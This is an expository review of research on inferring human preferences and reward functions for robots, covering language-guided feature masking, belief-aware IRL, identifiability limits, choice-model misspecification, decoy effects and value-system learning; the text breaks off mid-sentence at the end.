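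People often talk while they teach, and *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses what they say to narrow down the possible explanations of a demonstration. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". Nineteen numbers describe the scene, giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the scene and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The reward is a neural network over these numbers, so nobody has to list attributes in advance, but somebody has to decide what the scene description includes.

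The network learns by minimising the sum of two terms. The first measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations. The second is a penalty λ multiplied by how much the reward changes when random noise alters a number marked as irrelevant. Suppose the instruction concerns only the laptop, but shifting the person's position changes the reward at one point on the path from 5.0 to 4.7. With λ at 10, the value used in simulation, this adds 3 to the total. The network therefore learns a reward that doesn't depend on the person's position, even if all the demonstrated paths passed close to them.

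A simpler method would delete the numbers marked irrelevant, but then a mistake by the language model could not be undone. In simulation, deletion performed poorly with the language model's own marks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The penalty tolerated mistakes better because strong evidence in the demonstrations could outweigh it. A network that received the instruction as an extra input, without any marks, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

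Hwang and colleagues also measured how good the marks were.

| Instruction | Of the numbers marked relevant, share that were | Of the relevant numbers, share that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

If the model marks an irrelevant number as relevant, the main effect is that learning the reward takes more demonstrations, because they must also show that the number doesn't matter. Marking a relevant number as irrelevant means that training pushes the reward not to depend on something the person cares about. Clarifying the instruction reduced the first error but not the second.

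A second model, GPT-5, clarifies an instruction like "Stay away" by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and inferring what the person was avoiding. In tests with six simple preferences, its clarifications included the right answer 76.4% of the time. For training, Hwang and colleagues used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. They could identify that round only because they knew the right answers, so the results with clarified instructions are probably somewhat optimistic.

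The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real arm. They measured how much worse the best path under each learned reward was than the truly best path. This loss was 45% lower with the language model's marks than without any marks, and 59% lower with perfect marks, so errors in the marks reduced the benefit.

The method assumes that the instruction covers everything the person cares about. If someone says "Stay away from the laptop" while the demonstrations also happen to stay far from the table, the method can resolve the ambiguity. But if the person in our example only says "Keep the cup upright", the method would mark the laptop as irrelevant even if it interpreted the instruction accurately. The robot would then learn to ignore the laptop because the person forgot to mention it.

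### Comparing two paths instead of demonstrating again

Asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who already found it hard to control everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep the variance test and the language model's filter, but have the robot ask which of two paths the person prefers. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the weights from the original demonstrations and edits it according to how well they revealed each attribute:

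| Attribute | What the robot believes before the first question |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | The estimate and uncertainty from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Nothing, so the demonstrations have no influence on the weight |
| Irrelevant | The weight is probably close to zero |

The robot is now most uncertain about the underspecified weights, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about pairs of paths that differ in, for example, their distance from the laptop. Without the edits, the first few answers would have to correct what the robot had wrongly learned from the demonstrations.

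The language model judges each attribute's relevance ten times, and the share of "irrelevant" votes determines how firmly the robot holds that attribute's weight near zero. Suppose a typical well-demonstrated weight has a standard deviation of 0.10. The rule then sets the precision, one divided by the variance, to the share of "irrelevant" votes multiplied by 100. Ten votes give a standard deviation of 0.10, and six give 0.13, so the robot holds the weight near zero almost as firmly after six votes as after ten.

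If the language model wrongly rejects an attribute, answers to ordinary comparisons can still correct the mistake, but they have to outweigh a strong starting belief against that attribute. Correction is harder when the robot also explains its questions. After asking the person to focus on the laptop, the robot assumes the answer depends only on the laptop, so the answer gives no direct evidence about a rejected attribute. An error in the variance test is easier to correct. If the test flags a well-demonstrated attribute, the robot discards good evidence and starts with a worse reward, but later answers can replace the lost evidence.

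In two simulated scenes, with one or two neglected attributes, the edited starting point improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the unedited demonstrations. Adding explanations had a mixed effect. When the demonstrator had neglected one attribute, performance rose quickly and then declined. The answers kept increasing the weight on that attribute, and because the weight vector has a maximum length, the other weights shrank. If the maximum length is 1 and the weight on the laptop reaches 0.9, the vector of remaining weights can have a length of at most 0.44. An answer that concerns only the laptop can't show how much tilt a person would accept to avoid the laptop, so a robot that asks only such questions doesn't learn the trade-off rate.

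Another twelve people answered ten questions for each of two neglected attributes in four conditions, with and without the edited starting point and with and without explanations. The edited starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", a problem that also appeared in simulation.

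As in the study with demonstrations, the researchers told the robot which attributes were underspecified. They also generated the original demonstrations by computer. This study therefore tested whether people can answer targeted questions, but not whether the robot can work out which attributes to ask about.

Merker and colleagues compared these participants with those who had guided the arm in response to explanations. They found that answering questions was far less physically demanding, at 3.8 out of 100 compared with 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but this difference was not significant. The reduction in effort is mainly physical, and the comparison gives no clear evidence that choosing between paths is mentally easier.

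### Revising the list of attributes

A robot can ask good questions about the laptop only if the laptop is on its list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that changes the list itself. After watching the robot, a person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model, GPT-4o, makes up to three kinds of edit:

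1. It adds an attribute if the list doesn't cover the correction, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It generalises an attribute if the correction seems to have a broader purpose, so distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices.
3. It removes attributes that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a bowl.

Maximum entropy IRL then estimates the weights from demonstrations using the new list. FLEX assumes that corrections reveal which attributes matter but not how much, so saying "Stay even further away from the laptop" has no direct effect on the weight. FLEX also assumes that the robot has a description of each object's properties, because it can't generalise to electronics unless something identifies the phone as electronic.

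The researchers tested FLEX on a grid in seven situations that needed different combinations of edits. Its average score was between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path. The method from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which only adds attributes, scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99.

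When the researchers tested each kind of edit separately, the language model made a mistake in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for removing. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one mistake. A later edit can sometimes repair an earlier one, for instance by removing an attribute added by mistake. A wrong removal is more serious, since the demonstrations can't set a weight for an attribute that is no longer on the list. The person would have to notice the mistake in the robot's behaviour and correct the robot again.

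Such mistakes can stay hidden. In one simulated sequence, a robot carrying a full cup of coffee has learned to avoid the laptop but not the phone. The phone is in the same place as the laptop, so the robot avoids both and the person approves. The error appears only when someone removes the laptop and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. A person who sees the robot work at only one table can't tell whether its list is right for the next one.

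In a study with twelve people, participants thought FLEX understood their intent significantly better than either the method that only adds attributes or one that starts with a long list and removes items. They corrected the robot to match preferences that the researchers had chosen and that most people would share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive.

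Both methods by Merker and colleagues have a similar weakness. They prompt the language model to judge whether a "typical human" would consider an attribute necessary, and to answer no if the attribute's effect is unclear. In the coffee task, the researchers treat a bowl on the table as irrelevant. If the bowl is an heirloom, its owner may care about it more than the laptop, but a robot that follows the language model's judgement will never ask about it. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) let the language model question the person when its estimate is uncertain. This would help with the bowl only if the model were uncertain that the bowl was irrelevant.

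## Inferring weights from a person who misunderstands the options

A robot can have the right list of attributes and still misread someone, because people act on what they believe about the world. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants a coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard with buildings on every side. She could walk through one of the buildings, but she doesn't know it's unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked building, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

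Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal. People simplify because planning with every detail takes effort, so their errors are systematic, and more observations of the same kind won't average them out. An observer who overlooks people's construals could think that those who don't claim financial support have no interest in it, when they don't know they are eligible.

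### Inferring the picture and the preference together

To test this, Rane and colleagues used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of squares. Dark squares in a block are walls, but light squares, called notches, are passages. Four simulated demonstrators each crossed three mazes. They preferred either pink or yellow, and either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid, with one demonstrator for each combination. The hard case is the demonstrator who prefers pink but doesn't know about notches. She can reach pink without a notch in only one maze, so she goes to pink once and to yellow twice.

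Standard Bayesian IRL assumes that she plans with the true transition function T. Rane and colleagues instead infer her reward R together with T̃, the transition function she has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

In a simplified version, suppose a person who thinks she can reach both goals goes to her favourite 90% of the time, and a person who thinks she can reach only the yellow goal always goes there.

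| Favourite | Knows about notches | Probability of one pink and two yellow visits |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Pink | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Yellow | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes everyone knows about notches is 90% sure she prefers yellow, while an observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely is 83% sure she prefers pink.

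That conclusion depends on the one maze in which her misunderstanding made no difference. Without that maze, the second observer would give pink only 36%, and even an observer who knew for certain that she had missed the notches would stay at 50%. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (February 2025) proves more generally that when people evaluate an AI system from partial observations, even a completely correct model of their beliefs leaves some ambiguity about what they value unless further conditions hold.

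In the researchers' simulations, the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink in the hard case, while the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. The two methods did about equally well when the demonstrators knew about notches. The researchers knew which feature people might miss and programmed it into the joint method, an advantage it would lack elsewhere. They acknowledge that real settings have countless such features.

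They also give a formula, from earlier work by Viano and colleagues, for how much reward a robot could lose by ignoring the construal:

loss ≤ γ × |R|max × d / (1 − γ)².

|R|max is the largest reward in one step, and d measures the biggest mismatch between the true and imagined probabilities of the next state. Stepping into a notch always works in reality and never works in the demonstrator's mind, which gives d its maximum of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the limit is 180. But total discounted reward can't leave the range from −10 to 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. The formula shows that the danger grows with the size of the misunderstanding and the length of the plan, but it tells us nothing about the cost of missing a notch.

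Rane and colleagues then showed the four demonstrators' paths to 100 people and asked whether each demonstrator had realised they could use notches and whether they preferred pink. In the hard case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the others. People's average answers about preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation rests on only four points. The instructions warned participants that people might not notice the notches, and explained that everyone goes to their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that most people can use this information, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

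Alice may also discover next week that the building is unlocked. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning, whereas the earlier work it reviews on modelling people's errors assumed a fixed policy. Alice may also like the bakery because she believes, say, that its coffee is better. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues from this kind of dependence on beliefs that IRL recovers people's preferences, not the more basic reward function that helped to produce them.

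### Any reward fits some way of planning

Rane and colleagues allowed for one particular misunderstanding. If an observer assumes nothing about how a person plans, behaviour can't narrow down the reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. They suppose the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, and ask which pairs of planner and reward would produce that behaviour.

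On Monday, the cyclist chose a 12-minute path with 1 near-collision over an 8-minute path with 3. Three very different people would make the same choice.

| Person | Weight of a minute | Weight of a near-collision | How they choose | Cost of the path taken and the path refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 3 | Lowest cost | 15 and 17 |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −3 | Highest cost | −15 and −17 |
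| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Fixed habit | 0 and 0 |

The anti-rational person loves delays and near-collisions but always picks the option they like least. The indifferent person takes that path out of habit. All three would behave identically on every other day too, so watching them for longer wouldn't help us tell them apart. Any reward can fit the observed behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behaviour.

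This ambiguity matters a great deal to a robot, unlike the ambiguity about the scale of the weights. A robot that accepted the anti-rational explanation would steer the cyclist towards near-collisions. It can't avoid this risk by hedging. If two options could each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the worst possible mistake loses 2, and a robot that tosses a coin between them can still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half of the worst case.

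An obvious response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The indifferent explanation consists of the behaviour plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is almost as short as possible. So is an empty kind of rational explanation, in which the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do. On that account, Wednesday's slip was exactly what the cyclist wanted.
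3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to a program. The anti-rational explanation is therefore about as simple as the rational one.

Simplicity therefore can't distinguish the right reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity favours the empty explanations over the right one. They argue that a description of a realistic planner must specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is a single character.

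Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that other people's wants are unknowable. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The instructions in the maze study gave participants one such assumption, that everyone goes to their favourite goal when they think they can reach it, which rules out anyone being anti-rational or indifferent.

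An assumption about the reward can also help identify it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result by van der Laan and colleagues, who show that the reward becomes exactly identifiable if the observer knows of some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, it would be enough to know that doing nothing always has a reward of zero. But the observer still needs the right model of how the person chooses.

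### Learning how someone plans

One way to get such a model is to learn it from data, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried to do. Its example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late because they underestimated the work. A robot that instead assumed the student had given in to short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

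Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to model the person's planning and worked backwards through it to infer the reward. They tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, in random grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The table shows how much reward a robot earned when it planned using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

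| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisy-rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned from a near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
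| Easily tempted, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |

Modest assumptions therefore narrowed the set of possible rewards. Without the near-optimal start or any known rewards, the network's average score fell to about zero, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of planning with a neural network outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for the six demonstrators without noise, since the exact planner beat the learned ones on all six even though it had the wrong model of five. But the exact planner failed badly in several cases with noise, and on average it did much worse than the learned ones. An exact planner that allowed for noise would make a fairer comparison. The scores are also a lenient test of the inferred rewards, because a robot that identifies the best square and goes there will score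 well even if it has misjudged the other six.

A person's bias can even make their reward easier to infer, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

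### How wrong the choice model can be

Most IRL methods assume a standard choice model instead of learning the planner, and rely on that model being close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. A method that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. With the noisy-rational model, the learned reward gives the correct best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the model's exponential rule. The learned reward also ranks all the other policies correctly only if the mistakes follow that rule exactly, in which case the method can be wrong only about the rationality coefficient.

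Suppose that avoiding a near-collision is worth 4.5 minutes to the cyclist, who chooses at random the 20% of the time their mind wanders and otherwise takes the better path. They then take the better path 90% of the time on both Monday's and Tuesday's pairs, although it saves the equivalent of 5 minutes on Monday and only half a minute on Tuesday. As before, the noisy-rational model infers equal differences in cost from equal frequencies, so it estimates that avoiding a near-collision is worth 3 minutes. The robot chooses the right path in both cases, but it would wrongly reject a new path that avoids a near-collision for 4 extra minutes. More data on the same two pairs would not correct the estimate and would make the robot more confident in it.

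Errors about the world are harder to tolerate. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer must have the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly right to be sure of identifying the best policies, but they presumed that small errors would do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that even with an arbitrarily small error, the learned reward can be very far from the true one.

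Suppose an observer thinks a turn is equally likely to lead to a quiet street or a busy one, but the true odds are 51 to 49. A reward of 1,000 for the quiet street and −1,000 for the busy one averages zero under the observer's odds, so the observer can't tell it apart from no reward. Under the true odds it averages 20. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for tiny errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations.

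These are worst cases over every possible reward, including absurd ones. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might remove the harmful ones, as long as the true reward remains among them. A weighted sum of a few named attributes, with limits on the weights, would exclude the rewards of plus and minus 1,000. This is a good reason to use a short list of attributes, but a shorter list is more likely to omit something the person cares about.

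### Choosing by one attribute at a time

So far the person has had stable weights, even if they acted on them badly. Research on choices with several attributes suggests that some people don't use weights at all. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) asked people which COVID-19 patient should get the only available ventilator when every patient would die without it.

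| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Life expectancy after survival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years |
| B | 21% | 15 years |
| D | 16% | 13 years |

Someone who always picks the patient most likely to survive will choose A, no matter how many years B would gain. Psychologists call this rule non-compensatory, because a high score on one attribute can't make up for a low score on another. When Heydari and colleagues asked which policy a hospital should adopt, 17% of laypeople and 14% of clinicians chose this rule, and it had the highest average approval in both groups.

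A weighted sum can imitate the rule if it gives survival an enormous weight, but not if the person ignores small differences. For example, a doctor might go by the chance of survival but treat a gap of less than 5 percentage points as a tie and then go by life expectancy. Another imaginary patient, C, has a 17% chance of survival and 19 years to live.

- A and B are 4 points apart, so the doctor picks B, who would live longer.
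- B and C are 4 points apart, so the doctor picks C.
- A and C are 8 points apart, so the doctor picks A.

Any score that ranks B above A and C above B must also rank C above A, so no weighted sum or other fixed cost function fits these choices. An analyst using the noisy-rational model would have to count at least one of the three choices as a mistake, even though the doctor followed the rule perfectly.

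### An extra option that changes the apparent weights

Patient D is worse than B on both attributes, so D should make no difference to anyone choosing between A and B. Heydari and colleagues showed 618 clinicians only A and B, and showed 638 others all three patients. Adding D raised the share who chose B from 37% to 45%. This is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it on every attribute. Laypeople showed the effect when the choice involved the ventilator, where B's share rose from 38% to 48%, but not when it involved a scarce drug, although the patients' figures were almost the same in both cases.

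*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* describes the two principles that this violates. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Under regularity, a weaker principle, adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The noisy-rational model implies both.

Adding D appears to change the clinicians' weights. Patient A has 4 more percentage points of survival and B has 4 more years, so in the noisy-rational model the log odds of choosing A over B are 4 times the difference between the weight of a point and the weight of a year. The odds are 63 to 37 without D and 54 to 45 with it, which gives differences in weights of 0.13 and 0.05. Differences between clinicians can't explain this, because the researchers randomly assigned them to the two groups, and anyone with fixed weights who prefers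 A to B would still prefer A after D was added.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that people could produce the effect by ranking the options on each attribute separately and then combining the ranks, most simply by adding them. When A and B are the only patients, each ranks first on one attribute and second on the other, so they tie at 3. With D present, A drops to third on life expectancy and totals 4, while B stays at 3 and wins.

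Another explanation is attention. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) presents a model in which noticing D reminds people of B, so they consider B when they might otherwise have overlooked it. The model also covers decoys that people can see but can't choose. In that case, a robot that recorded only the available options would miss the cause of the person's choice.

A robot could also describe the effect without explaining it. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a formula in which an option's value is the value it would have on its own, plus a term for each other option present, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. For the clinicians, D's presence adds 0.35 more to B than to A. With ten options, the complete formula has 512 terms per option, so a robot would need a lot of data or a limit on how many options can interact.

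In the related compromise effect, an option becomes more attractive when a new one makes it the middle choice. Heydari and colleagues tested this on laypeople by adding a patient with a 16% chance of survival and 22 years to live, which put B in the middle. Among those who chose A or B, the share choosing B went from 39% to 37%, which is no evidence of the effect. *Swipe now, regret later* did find the effect when people chose between products, and it was larger when they paid in cash than by credit card. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, British wine buyers favoured bottles that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, more strongly than the researchers considered rational. Frequent buyers showed far less of this bias, so experience may matter as well.

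A robot therefore can't apply one standard correction for context. Ho and Griffiths make the same point about heuristics in general. They say that adding heuristics to a model may improve its predictions in the situations psychologists have studied, but that it is hard to know which heuristic people will use in a new situation.

Even if a model predicted every clinician's choice, we would still have to decide whether a robot should adopt the weights clinicians show with D present or those they show without D. Heydari and colleagues found that people's choices often contradicted the policies they endorsed. For example, 23% of clinicians favoured multiplying each patient's chance of survival by their life expectancy, which gives 2.75 expected years for A and 3.15 for B. Under that policy the ventilator goes to B whether or not D is present, yet most of the clinicians who saw only A and B chose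 A. Heydari and colleagues recommend that hospitals set a policy in advance and have independent decision-makers apply it.

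## People and groups whose weights differ

The clinicians who chose between ventilator patients also disagreed about which policy a hospital should adopt. A machine that serves many people faces such differences even if it infers each person's weights perfectly. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether IRL can detect differences between groups. They doubt that one moral code can suit every culture, and propose that an AI system should learn local values by observation, as a child does.

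They used a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen and score 10 points for every onion soup they deliver within 60 seconds. The left chef has a short walk to the onions, and the right chef has a long one. The left chef can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this takes time and therefore lowers the left chef's score.

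The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round they all played the left chef. Without their knowledge, the right chef was a program that signalled for help whenever it passed the shared counter empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation within either group, so the groups overlapped heavily.

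For training, the researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings, each starting when a participant picks up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Only 476 ended in sharing. The learner received nine attributes, coded as 18 numbers, covering the chef's position relative to the onions, the counter and the stove, the direction the chef is facing, progress along the shortest path to the stove, and whether there is an onion on the counter, in the pot, in the chef's hands or in the other chef's hands. The researchers then used maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network for the reward, to learn one reward from the Latino participants and another from the White participants. For comparison, they also trained one agent only on recordings that ended in sharing and one only on the rest.

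Oliveira and colleagues compared the rewards by dividing the average reward along a sharing path by the average along a cooking path. From highest ratio to lowest, the four agents ranked as expected: always sharing, Latino, White, never sharing. The Latino agent also had a higher ratio than the White agent in six new kitchens, whether helping took fewer steps than cooking, more steps or about the same number.

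### From onions to money

The last test applied the learned rewards to a different problem. An agent starts with 5 units of money and a neighbour starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the agent either keeps its money or gives 1 unit away. On average, the agent earns about 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it can barely support itself. The neighbour earns only about 0.25.

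The researchers matched the attributes by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", with a reward of 1. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", with a reward of 0.27 for the Latino agent and 0.08 for the White agent. They also added a penalty for running out of money. The Latino agent donated more often, and both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the neighbour had run out.

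This shows that a reward can carry over to a task with different actions. It is little evidence of how Latino or White people would treat a poorer neighbour, because no people played the donation game. The agent with the larger reward for the neighbour's money gave more money away, as we would expect from the numbers the researchers put in. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing the prediction on people, and acknowledge that a failed prediction would mean the agents were culturally misaligned. They cite a finding that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The weight learned from the onion task might likewise depend on its kitchen setting.

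It is also unclear whether culture explains the difference in the first round. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers name gender and political leaning as other possible influences on sharing. Participants earned $2 however many soups they delivered, so generosity in the game cost them no real money.

The participants' behaviour also changed quickly. In the second round everyone played the disadvantaged chef, and the program gave onions to a random half of them. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was no longer significant by then. An agent trained on the third round might therefore have learned different "cultural" weights from the same people.

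Even a perfect estimate of a group's average weights would describe many of its members poorly. It could also reproduce the group's prejudices, because IRL cannot distinguish customs worth keeping from those worth dropping. Oliveira and colleagues propose filters on what the system learns and does, so someone outside the learning process has to decide what to filter.

### What a value means and how much it counts

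Two people can behave differently because they give helpfulness different weights, or because they disagree about what counts as helpful. One player may think a good partner hands over an onion whenever asked, while another may think a good partner lets the other chef play without interruption. The kitchen study cannot separate these explanations because it infers a single reward from each group's actions.

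*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a grounding from a value system. The grounding defines what each value means in a particular setting by giving every trajectory a score for it. The value system specifies how much the person cares about each score. In the cyclist example, the grounding measures the attributes and the value system supplies the weights.

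Their running example has two routes and two values, with scores that are negative because they measure costs.

| | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still takes the slower highway, because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time. She would drive through the city centre only if her weight on efficiency were more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times her weight on sustainability. That threshold depends on the units, so "she values efficiency twice as much" has no meaning without the grounding. If the numbers on the fuel scale were halved, a driver with the same weights of 2 and 1 would choose the city.

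Demonstrations are a poor way to learn a grounding. If the most sustainable option is always A, watching someone choose it shows that A beats B and C but not how B compares with C. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead ask experts to compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and to say how large the difference is. They encode the answer as a number y between 0 and 1 by applying the noisy-rational formula to the two scores. Here y measures how much better the first trajectory is, rather than how often someone would choose it.

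For the two routes, y is 0.57 on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. Working backwards, we find that the city centre is better by 0.3 on efficiency and worse by 0.8 on sustainability, and the ratio of these differences gives the threshold of 2.7. We couldn't find the threshold if we knew only that one route is faster and the other uses less fuel.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a learner that perfectly fits such answers recovers every trajectory's score up to a constant, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories. The constant is the same for every trajectory, so it never changes a choice. If the score is a weighted sum of p measurements, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough. People will rarely give exact values of y, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating y from the ratings.

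Once the grounding is known, maximum entropy IRL estimates each person's weights from their behaviour. This step assumes that people follow their values consistently, consider other motives only to break ties, and never give any value a negative weight.

### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps on simulated people. In the first test, firefighters in a burning building weigh professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives above all else. Evacuating people from a fierce fire scores well on proximity but badly on professionalism if the firefighter knows little about the building. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned grounding ranked pairs of trajectories correctly about 99% of the time for every mixture of the two values. The second step recovered the weights almost exactly. For a firefighter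 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, it found 0.201 and 0.800.

The second test used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. Drivers cared about sustainability (fuel), efficiency (time) and comfort, which was lower on faster roads. The learned grounding was almost perfect. The learned policies chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties, but the learned weights were often wrong.

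| True weights on sustainability, comfort, efficiency | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about fuel, but the method gives fuel 15% of the total weight. Fast roads also save fuel in this simulation, so a driver in a hurry behaves much like one who wants to protect the environment. More data would not have helped, because the researchers gave the method the drivers' complete policies rather than a sample of trips. The mistake is harmless on this map, but if electric cars or a fuel tax broke the link between time and fuel, a robot with the learned weights could choose a slower route to save fuel, which the driver doesn't care about.

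Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the errors to the correlation between the values. Noise may also have mattered, because the simulated firefighters chose with some randomness while the drivers always took their best route. Perfect choices, like the cyclist's, only narrow the weights to a range.

### Sorting people into groups

Learning a separate set of weights for everyone takes a lot of data, while a single set for everyone ignores their differences. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for a middle course, with one grounding for the whole society and a small number of value systems. Each person compares pairs of trajectories on every value separately and then overall. The algorithm repeats two steps:

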